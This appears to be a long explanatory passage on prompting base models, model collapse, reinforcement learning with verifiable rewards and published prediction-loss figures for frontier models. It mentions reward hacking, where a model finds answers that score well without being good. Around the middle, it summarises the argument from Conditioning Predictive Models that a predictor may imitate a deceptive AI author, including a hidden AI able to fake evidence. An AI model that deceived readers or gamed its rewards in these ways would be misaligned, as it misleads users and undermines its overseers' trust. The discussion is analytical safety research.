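p(solution | prompt) = Σ p(kind | prompt) · p(solution | kind, prompt)

The table uses invented figures for a model that knows the solution. A formal title and abstract are 100 times as common in claimed solutions, right or wrong, as in general discussions. The other added detail, a report that several experts have checked the proof, is 1,000 times as common with correct solutions as with wrong ones or general discussions.

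| Kind of document | Bare prompt | With a title and abstract | With the experts' report as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion of why the problem is still open | 90% | 8.3% | 4.3% |
| Mistaken solution | 9.99% | 91.7% | 47.8% |
| Correct solution | 0.01% | 0.09% | 47.9% |

The title and abstract make the model write much more confidently, but the document is now very probably a mistaken solution. The experts' report helps because it is more likely to accompany a correct solution than a mistaken one. Raising a probability of 1 in 10,000 to even odds takes about 13 bits of such evidence. Some discoveries could take far more, and Millidge suspects that a user might have to put so much into the prompt that they would nearly have derived the answer themselves.

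In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues prompted a version of GPT-3.5 with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that there is no single solution. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, it wrote that the report contained a full solution and began to outline one. They couldn't tell whether this was the model's best attempt or just the kind of text it predicted would follow such a title. The model had received further training after pretraining, so it wasn't a pure predictor, but they found that the base model didn't seem to predict a real solution after the title alone either.

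A user might instead ask for a textbook from 2050. The training data includes no text from 2050, but it includes plenty of present-day writing presented as if it came from the future. Hubinger and colleagues found that another version of GPT-3.5 often classified newspaper articles as inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, even if it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. The pattern was erratic, and a model might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100.

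Developers could make such requests more meaningful. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training a model on texts in date order, so that it always has to predict text written later than anything it has seen. Developers could also label every training text with its true date and web address, then ask for a page with a future date. Even so, the result would only be a forecast, no better than the model's understanding. Talkie's description of a 2026 full of steamships may be an example of a real forecast that is badly wrong.

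janus recommends asking for the process of discovery instead of the finished result. A published solution usually presents its conclusions in a tidy order that has little to do with how anyone found them. If a prompt calls for notes from a careful investigation, the model can work through intermediate steps before it commits itself to an answer. The steps still have to be ones it can predict.

The more impressive the requested text, the more likely it is that the prompt is something other than the start of a real example. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the model may treat a description of a brilliant solution as fiction or an April Fools' joke. It may also treat the description as a prompt written for a language model, and continue by writing a longer prompt.

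The model may also conclude that an AI wrote the text. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the likeliest players would have been outstanding people, but by 2022 they would almost certainly have been computers. Suppose that AI systems write 1% of the documents of some kind, and that one in 1,000 of theirs reaches a very high standard, compared with one in a million of those by people. Given a document of that standard, the probability that an AI wrote it is

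(0.01 × 0.001) / (0.01 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.000001) ≈ 91%

A good predictor would then write what such an AI would probably write. Hubinger and colleagues regard this as dangerous because the imagined AI might be trying to deceive its readers. The predictor doesn't have to be superintelligent for this to cause harm, just as a person doesn't have to be superintelligent to convincingly imitate a manipulative machine.

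Hubinger and colleagues consider prompts that make it less likely that the text was written by an AI, such as a description of a world where a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. But if the model assigns a 1 in 10,000 probability to a powerful hidden AI already existing and being able to fake any evidence, then a prompt describing events with a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring naturally makes the hidden AI the more likely explanation. They conclude that prompting can safely draw out abilities up to the human level, or perhaps slightly above it, but nothing beyond what any human society could produce.

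Their analysis assumes that the model behaves as a predictor, which further training with rewards may change. An AI author is also no longer a sign that a solution is fake, because text from late 2026 includes correct proofs by AI systems. A model trained on that text might reasonably expect an AI's mathematical paper to be right. The model would still have to be able to work out the proof itself, because a prompt can change which author it predicts but can't give it that author's abilities.

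In the earlier example, the model already had the ability. If a user generated 10,000 continuations of the bare prompt, about one would contain the correct solution. But about 1,000 others would contain mistaken solutions, and the user would need some way to identify the correct one.

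## Training a language model on its own output, with and without a check

A developer who runs short of text can have a language model write more, much as AlphaGo Zero generated all its own training games and became superhuman. A Reddit user called felis-parenthesis, whose comment appears on the website The Jolly Contrarian, argued that the two cases differ because a Go game has a result. When a Go program plays itself, both sides follow the rules and one wins, so it adds a genuine game to its training data. Even if both sides played badly, the winner did something right. A language model's own text has no such result to separate true statements from false ones. The commenter expected that if developers kept adding that text to the training data, the model would drift, "first into surrealism and then psychosis".

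### Generated text without a check

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million adjustable numbers. The researchers trained it further on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on such articles from 115 to 34. They then gave the model every 64-token passage in the training set and had it write the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial training set as large as the original. They trained a new copy of the model on this set, had that copy write the next set, and repeated the process for several generations.

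Training with none of the original articles kept in the data worsened perplexity on real text by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture and some muddled dates, while the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

Rare facts vanish first. Suppose a model reproduces the frequencies in its training text perfectly, and a certain fact makes up a fraction q of the statements. A new text of M statements leaves that fact out with probability

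(1 − q)^M

A fact that appears once in 1,000 statements has a 37% chance of being missing from a generated text of 1,000 statements. If it is missing, neither the next model nor any later one can learn it. Over enough generations, only one statement survives. Shumailov and colleagues probably sped up the decline by generating text with a search for likely continuations, which favoured common phrases from the start.

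Keeping a random 10% of the original articles in each generation made the damage minor. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept all the earlier text, since developers have no reason to throw it away. They trained small models from scratch on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model then generated new stories for training the next one. The table gives the prediction loss on real stories for a model with 9 million adjustable numbers.

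| Training text after the first round | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original stories plus all generated stories | 1.82 | 1.74 | – |
| Newest generated stories only | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Newest generated stories only, in growing amounts | 1.82 | 2.18 | – |
| Newest generated stories only, written at a temperature of 0.3 | 1.82 | 5.82 | 9.85 |

They also proved a version of this result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. After n rounds, the expected error is a constant multiplied by one of these sums:

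- newest data only: 1 + 1 + 1 + … = n
- newest data only, in growing amounts: 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n
- all data kept: 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

After ten rounds, the sums are 10, 2.93 and 1.55. The third stays below 1.65 however many rounds follow, because the noise from each new round counts for less and less in the growing collection.

Model collapse isn't inevitable, although *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a theoretical result in which it persists even when developers mix real and generated data. Part of the disagreement is over the definition of collapse, since Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model avoids collapse if its error stays bounded.

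Avoiding a decline is a long way from self-improvement. The loss fell from 1.82 to 1.74, but the later models also trained for longer. In another run with a fifth of the stories, adding three rounds of generated text lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28, but going through the original stories three times lowered it further, to 1.99.

A developer could also filter the text before training on it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses this for linear regression and finds that filtering can make the next model better or worse, depending on how much data is generated, how selective the filter is and how biased it is. A poor filter may pass its own errors on to the next model.

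### Sampling, checking and reinforcing

For some tasks, a program can check the model's output. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from reinforcement learning, gives the examples of comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution and running code against tests. Such a program always gives the same output the same score and uses almost no compute. It is also harder to exploit than the learned network used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which only approximates human preferences.

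To train a model with these verifiable rewards, a developer has it write a group of answers to the same problem. The program gives each answer a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In GRPO, a widely used version of the method, training then compares each reward with the rest of the group to calculate the answer's advantage:

A(i) = (r(i) − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

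It adjusts the model's weights in the direction

Σ A(i) · ∇ ln p(answer i | problem)

where ∇ ln p is the direction that raises the log-probability of an answer fastest. Every token of a correct answer becomes more likely, and every token of a wrong one less likely. The table shows the advantages in a group of eight answers.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
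|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A lone success among failures gets a strong push, while a problem that the model always solves or never solves has no effect.

When the answer is correct, this is the same kind of adjustment that pretraining would make if the answer were in the training text. The model is still learning from its own output, but the program provides the equivalent of a winner in Go, which felis-parenthesis had said was missing.

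### Why prediction comes first

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the row of zeros is a serious problem, because the hardest problems are the ones where a model most needs to learn something. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The next table uses 64 tries. Its last two columns follow a comparison from Dwarkesh's interview with Eric Jang. A pass-or-fail result provides an average of −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which is never more than 1. A model that sees the correct answer and learns to predict it receives −log₂ p bits.

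| Success rate per try | Chance of any success in 64 tries | Bits from one pass-or-fail result | Bits from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Almost 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.2% | 0.011 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.006% | 0.00002 | 20 |

At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, about one group in 16 gets a reward, which is enough to start learning. At 1 in a million, only about one group in 16,000 does. If an untrained model picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, its chance of producing a particular ten-token answer is about 1 in 10^47. Pretraining raises the success rate enough for the model to learn from rewards.

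Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, trained a model that began close to the edge of this range. Its task was Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines numbers such as 4, 5, 7 and 9 to reach a target such as 24. The base model succeeded on about 1 try in 1,000, and training with rewards raised this to about 1 in 3. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work that similarly concludes that, in many cases, reinforcement learning succeeds only if the base model already covers the desired answers well.

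Go programs can skip pretraining because two players who choose moves at random still finish the game, and one of them wins. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, add that a language model has vastly more possible actions than a Go program. This also makes it hard to copy the tree search that Go programs use. The search formula counts how often the program has tried each move, but Jang explains that a model writing a chain of reasoning will almost never take the same step twice. Training a network to judge a half-finished argument is also much harder than training one to judge a half-finished game.

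A 500-word page has about 670 tokens. Greene's figures for the larger Qwen3 model imply 2.4 bits per token, so the page provides about 1,600 bits. Grading an answer provides at most one bit, even if the answer is 10,000 tokens long, but that bit is entirely about success at the task, like the result of a Go game.

### Whether rewards add ability

Rewards can reinforce only answers that the model sometimes writes, so they may just make those answers more frequent. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. A single try measures how reliable the model is, while a few hundred tries give a rough estimate of how many problems it can solve at all.

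Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion adjustable numbers, on 2,000 competition-style mathematics problems and tested it on these and on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 try | Training problems, 256 tries | New problems, 1 try | New problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
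| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model did much better with one try, but the base model solved slightly more problems with 256 tries. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in problems with pictures. Given many tries at 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, a trained model solved 19, and its base model solved the same 19 and four more. The researchers concluded that the base model limits what this kind of training can achieve.

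Lucky guesses could explain some of the base model's successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 64% chance of getting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for five of the six they could judge. Guessing correctly is nearly impossible in programming, where the code has to pass a set of tests.

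They sometimes accepted flawed reasoning as valid, though. One solution they print as a correct example adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel out, and the final answer, 73, is right. A program that checks only the final answer would have given this solution full reward.

Distillation, in which a model learns to predict solutions written by a stronger model, did extend the range of problems solved. In these experiments, new ability came from predicting better text and not from rewards. But the runs were short, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change the result. ProRL, a 2025 paper by Liu, Diao and colleagues, argues that it would. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the argument that, with unfamiliar tasks and enough training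 time, rewards can lead a model to new solutions.

Some of the dispute is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a problem with five steps. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If training with rewards raises the rate for each step to 70%, the probability rises to 0.7⁵, or 17%. The model has learned no new steps, but it can now solve in a few tries a problem it almost always failed before.

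To test this, the researchers made up four small algebra systems, so that no model could have memorised the answers. One imitates the rotors of an Enigma cipher machine, where adding "B, B, C" to "A, C, Z" gives "B, D, B". They rewarded models only for single operations and then tested them on chains of two to five. The trained models could solve 22.6% of the problems the base models had failed in all 128 tries, with an average success rate of 60%. Some models, mainly Llama and Gemma, got worse at some single operations, because training maximises the average reward and can improve some skills while making another worse.

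A model that fails a problem 128 times may still be able to solve it. With a 0.24% chance of success per try, it would solve the problem at least once in 128 tries 27% of the time, and at least once in 1,000 tries 91% of the time. Wang and colleagues treat 128 failures as a lack of ability, but Yue and colleagues, who allow up to 1,024 tries on some tests, might say that the same model could already solve the problem.

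The difference matters more for longer work. If a task has 50 steps and every one must succeed, raising the reliability of each step from 70% to 99% raises the chance of success from about 1 in 55 million to 61%. No realistic number of extra tries at 70% would achieve the same result. Rewards can therefore put new kinds of task within reach even if they only make existing skills more reliable.

Zhou and Li use their Countdown experiment to explain how training can both widen and narrow a model's range. They could list every solution to every puzzle, so they knew which solutions the model had stopped finding.

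| Training steps | Solved in 1 try | Solved in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.1% | 22.8% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% |

The final model finds a wider range of solutions than the base model, but a much narrower range than the model at step 50. The early gain is partly superficial, because fewer than 3% of the base model's answers were in the required format, but the later loss is real. Zhou and Li traced the loss to how the model begins a solution. When they supplied the first number and operation of a neglected type of solution, the final model's success rate on it rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. The model could still carry out these solutions but had almost stopped starting them. An opening that does badly early in training becomes less likely, which leaves fewer chances to discover that it works. Blending some of the final model's weights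 with those from step 50 recovered part of the lost variety without reducing accuracy on a single try.

Cai and colleagues tried to extend the range of problems a model can solve. They gave the model 256 tries at each problem to find those at or just beyond its reach, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then resumed training with ordinary rewards. They repeated this three times. Across five models, the share of problems solved in 256 tries rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while training with rewards alone lowered it by 0.5. The teacher's solutions were again text to predict, but there were so few that the rewards probably played a large part in turning them into a general skill.

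*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) notes that base models already check their work and go back to correct mistakes, so rewards didn't create these habits from nothing. The evidence suggests that rewards mostly strengthen abilities the model learned from prediction, and extend them where the model already succeeds occasionally. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models and short training runs, so it is weak evidence about the limits of the far larger models and runs at the leading laboratories.

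### Models that set their own problems

Training with verifiable rewards still requires problems, and people have written most of them. In Go, self-play solves this by supplying an opponent of the right strength. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does something similar with programming puzzles. One language model invents the puzzles and solves them, and a computer runs the code to check the answers. The model might have to work out what a program outputs for a given input, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples.

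The model earns one reward for solving a puzzle and another for inventing a useful one. The reward for inventing a puzzle is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver never succeeds. A puzzle solved in one of eight tries earns 0.875, one solved in seven of eight earns 0.125, and an impossible one earns nothing. This keeps the puzzles hard but solvable as the model improves. The trained model did better on a combination of coding and mathematics tests than similar models that had learned from tens of thousands of problems written by people. The "zero" in the name refers to the absence of such problems from this stage of training, which came after pretraining.

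*SPIRAL* (Liu, Guertler and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model by having it play tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game against itself, with the rules determining who won. Training on the poker game alone improved the model's results in mathematics more than training it to imitate 25,000 expert games did. Self-play in Go or chess does not improve a program's results in other subjects. Pretraining is the most likely reason for the difference, because a model that has already learned to reason in words may apply better habits of calculation to other subjects.

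A later system, R-Zero (Huang and colleagues, 2025), had one copy of a model write mathematics problems and another solve them, without a program to check the answers. It treated the solver's most common answer as correct. This improved the models at first, but as the problems got harder, the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds. As with the weak chess players, a vote can't remove shared mistakes, so some of the danger of training on unchecked text returns when there is no outside check.

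### Experience and prediction as foundations

David Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, think such methods should replace human text as the main source of progress. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitation is approaching its limits in mathematics, programming and science, because human data can't contain discoveries that nobody has made. They want systems to learn over long periods from the results of their own actions. Rewards would come from measurements of the world instead of a person's opinion of an answer. For example, a health assistant might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep.

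Silver and Sutton also argue that a system trained to think like people inherits their mistakes. If it were trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago, it might explain a physical event by the actions of spirits. To do better, it would need to make predictions, run experiments and see the results. The earlier case of Mercury's orbit was similar, because the existing record couldn't settle which theory was right. Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence to pursue superintelligence through learning from experience.

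One of their own examples, DeepMind's theorem-proving system AlphaProof, shows how much prediction can still contribute. AlphaProof first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated around 100 million more through reinforcement learning, so it didn't start from random symbols. Starting from nothing would be even harder in the open world, where random actions rarely achieve anything worth rewarding.

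Jakub Pachocki sees prediction as central. In The Transcript Desk's interview *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he says GPT models have always been exciting because they learn from what is in front of them, and that reinforcement learning trains them to do this more efficiently. He also expects better pretraining to let models manage longer tasks, even without much more reinforcement learning. Yet he agrees that a model meant to cure cancer may have to run experiments and learn from the results. The practical disagreement is therefore more about how much human text a system should learn from first than about whether experience matters.

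Yue and colleagues call pretraining a "double-edged sword" because it makes sensible answers likely enough for rewards to work, but also keeps the model close to the kinds of reasoning people already use. An approach that no human text suggests may be so unlikely that the model never tries it. AlphaGo Zero had no such bias towards human moves, but AlphaGo Master became superhuman even though it started from human games.

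### What a program can check

Mathematics comes closest to Go in this respect. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, so a proof with two errors that cancel out would be rejected. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. When it could not solve a problem, it generated many variations and trained on those until it could solve the original, which is close to how a Go program practises.

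The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much stronger evidence against a human ceiling than any pass@k curve for a 7-billion-parameter model. But a proof checker only establishes that a conclusion follows. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, and no program can determine whether a new theory is interesting.

Outside mathematics, checks are usually weaker. Code can pass every test and still fail on a case the tests left out. *What Broke & Why* advises developers to make a task verifiable whenever they can, but accepts that general helpfulness mostly can't be verified. To train for helpfulness, developers have to use a learned reward, and the model may find answers that score well without being good.

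In the interview, Pachocki says that mathematics was useful for developing reasoning models because its problems can be as hard as one likes and still have a definite answer. He expects reinforcement learning to work in less measurable fields too, and points out that progress can be hard to judge even with a precise goal. If a mathematics problem takes a year, the solution may be easy to recognise, but it may be very hard to tell whether the first day's work was any good. He suggests that pretraining helps because it gives a model some idea of what good unfinished work looks like.

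This would give the predictor the role that the value estimate v has in Go. But AlphaZero corrected its estimates using the results of millions of finished games, and nobody can run millions of year-long research projects to correct a language model's estimates.

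## What lower prediction loss has brought in frontier models

Training with rewards works only if a model already succeeds sometimes, so a base model that predicts better should give this training more successes to reinforce. Until November 2026, outsiders couldn't check this for the leading models because developers kept their prediction losses secret. On November 22, Pachocki published OpenAI's losses from GPT-3.5 onwards as part of a proposal that developers agree on limits based on prediction loss. Kaplan responded 12 days later by publishing Anthropic's losses.

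### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI measured its base models on a fixed sample of its internal code. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes that quotes the team behind that model, says OpenAI used this code because it knows the code is not on the internet, so a model can't do well by having memorised it. The team joked that "a model is its monorepo loss". A monorepo is the single repository where a company keeps its code.

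Log-perplexity, the term used in OpenAI's chart, is another name for prediction loss (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main values, and *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) describes the abilities that Pachocki connects with them. The two middle columns are calculated from the losses.

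| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Abilities at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
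| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Not yet reached; Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

GPT-3.5 was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the model at 0.76 as if it were choosing between 2.1. This change is small next to the difference in ability, but it compounds because probabilities multiply along a text. Over 100 tokens of code, a loss lower by 0.23 per token makes the probability of the whole passage e^23, or about ten billion, times higher.

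The mathematics in the fourth row includes problems that OpenAI's researchers had thought about for years. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes the results OpenAI released on October 6 for 372 of the roughly 4,000 major open problems it had given to a model. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Its proofs covered 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics, and 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean.

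Each result took, on average, about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to 1 to 20 million tokens. Prediction loss doesn't measure how well a model uses those tokens. Pachocki accepts this, noting that step-by-step reasoning can greatly improve a model's results without lowering its loss.

Pachocki mainly argues that training a better predictor, or equivalently a better compressor, is still the source of these abilities, and that later training mostly draws them out. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) summarises Pachocki's practical reasons for tracking the loss. The loss reflects a wide range of abilities in one number, and it remains informative after models can answer every question on an ordinary test. Developers can also measure it before they begin reinforcement learning, so it might give early warning of abilities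 that no test covers yet.

OpenAI has found that as the loss falls, its models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, a model has only one pass through its network to produce each token, so this suggests that pretraining has taught it better methods.

The forecast for 0.68–0.70 has a weaker basis because it extends a pattern that Pachocki could describe only after the models existed. He also says that people don't yet have tests for the abilities that might appear in that range. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The pattern is a reason to expect something new at 0.70, but not any particular ability.

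### Faster progress in loss but not in test scores

Two days after OpenAI published its figures, METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). METR fitted two connected straight lines to the losses, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the ratio ranges from about 4 to 10 depending on how one fits the trend.

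The difference matters for Pachocki's forecast. OpenAI's unreleased model of November 2026 had a loss of 0.732. Getting from there to 0.70 would take about two and a half months at the faster rate and about a year and a half at the slower one.

If lower loss brings greater ability, scores on tests should also have started to rise faster in 2026. METR looked for this in the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates by combining many tests. Models have taken different tests, and the tests differ in difficulty, so a plain average would be misleading. The index instead assumes that a model with capability C gets a score on each test of

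1 / (1 + exp(−s(C − D)))

where D is the test's difficulty and s is how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. A statistical fit then finds the values of C, D and s that best match all the known scores. On a test with an invented difficulty of 130 and an s of 0.1, a model with an index of 127 would score 43% and one with an index of 149 would score 87%. The zero and the size of a point are arbitrary. Epoch AI set them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 150.

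Progress on the ECI and in OpenAI's loss has sped up at different times. Neither the ECI nor METR's own index shows a break in early 2026 that matches the one in OpenAI's loss. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best ECI score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning training. Yet Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

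OpenAI's priorities explain much of the earlier mismatch. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, Epoch AI (2025) argues that the company focused on further training a smaller model after pretraining, so GPT-5 probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also found that scores on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, did not accelerate in 2024, perhaps because developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on working under such restrictions. This fits the idea that the faster rise in the index came from reinforcement learning, although models also began using more computation per answer at about the same time.

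The timing at different companies supports the same conclusion. A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that the 2024 acceleration was visible for OpenAI's models but not for Anthropic's, whose scores began rising about twice as fast only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that each company's progress sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning.

On December 5, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation for the mismatch in 2026. Test scores depend both on how well a model predicts each token and on how effectively it uses many tokens to solve a problem. The ECI lets models write long answers, so progress in either can raise the score. If OpenAI's gains came mostly from better use of tokens until 2025 and mostly from better prediction in 2026, the index could have kept rising at a similar rate.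 This is plausible and consistent with the amount of reasoning behind the October mathematics, but METR offers it only as a hypothesis. An acceleration might also fail to show up in the index, because its points don't represent equal amounts of ability in any natural sense.

The break in the loss may be temporary. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and that the improvements then arrived together. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and GPT-6.2 Astra's in November 2026, OpenAI's loss fell from 0.91 to 0.761, an average of 0.04 a year. If gw is right, that average may be a better guide to the long run than either of METR's two rates.

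Anthropic's figures show a milder version of the same change. Its loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. An internal model reached 0.225 by November, a rate of about 0.04 a year. Anthropic used different test data, so its lower numbers don't mean that its models predict text better than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks the change is less clear at Anthropic partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

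Much of Anthropic's progress came from better methods. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, says that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capability to improved algorithms. Scaling laws describe the effect of more computation when the method stays the same, so they explain only part of such a fall in loss. Because methods change, Kaplan considers the loss a much better guide to a model's capability than the total computation used to train it.

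### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Comparing models whose losses are nearly equal is a cleaner way to find out what the loss doesn't measure. Kaplan did this with OpenAI's published losses and AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. 机器之心 reports the figures.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
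| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss fell by only 0.002 while the score rose by 22 points. The main change was reinforcement learning, which trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's public scores for o1 (142.67) and o3 (147.06) are close to Anthropic's, so the result doesn't depend on Anthropic's version of the index.

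OpenAI put far more computation into pretraining GPT-4.5 but did not train it to reason as o1 and o3 do. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and its score was 10 points higher, so better prediction probably helped. But o3 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, even though o3 was worse at prediction.

This is an imperfect natural experiment. OpenAI changed mostly one kind of training at a time, but the models also differ in size, age and training text, and two base models can have the same average loss on code without being equally good at everything else. There is also no figure for GPT-4.5 with o3's reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from these models whether a better predictor gains more from rewards, as Pachocki's view suggests, or whether the gains from the two kinds of training simply add up.

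The figures also don't imply that a given fall in loss always raises ability by the same amount. If every fall of 0.028 added 10 points, the fall from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have added about 50. The score rose by only 27, despite another year and a half of work on reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 may have had other advantages over GPT-4o, or points may be harder to gain at the top of the index.

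Among Anthropic's models, too, a higher score has not always come with a lower loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores were 130, 132.9 and 140.5. The largest increase came with 3.7, the first Claude model that could reason at length before answering. An internal model from August 2026 had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 compared with 0.243) but a slightly lower score (175.8 compared with 177.4).

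Over longer periods, scores do rise as loss falls. Claude Fable 5 had a loss of 0.250 and a score of 169.9, Fable 5.2 had 0.237 and 179.4, and the internal model of November, which is both Anthropic's best predictor and its most capable model, had 0.225 and 186.3. Anthropic was also improving its reinforcement learning throughout, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the rise in scores came from better prediction.

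Kaplan's comparison is therefore strong evidence that some gains in ability do not require a low loss. It is much weaker evidence against Pachocki's claim that training with rewards harnesses abilities learned through prediction, since o3's gains may have depended on abilities that GPT-4o already had. Testing that claim would require applying the same reinforcement learning to base models with very different losses.

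### Ability at a fixed loss

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* uses a regression, which can include many more models than these few pairs. It studies open-weight models, whose adjustable numbers anyone can download, because outsiders can measure the loss of their base models. The sample was 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion adjustable numbers. It included every model with an Epoch index score and an available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the machine used.

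Ivanov fitted the formula

index = a + b × loss of the base model + c × release date of the finished model

to these 19 cases. The number c gives the yearly rise in the index for models with the same loss, and it came to 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. If two base models predicted text equally well but one finished model came out a year later, the later one would be expected to score about 7 points more. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

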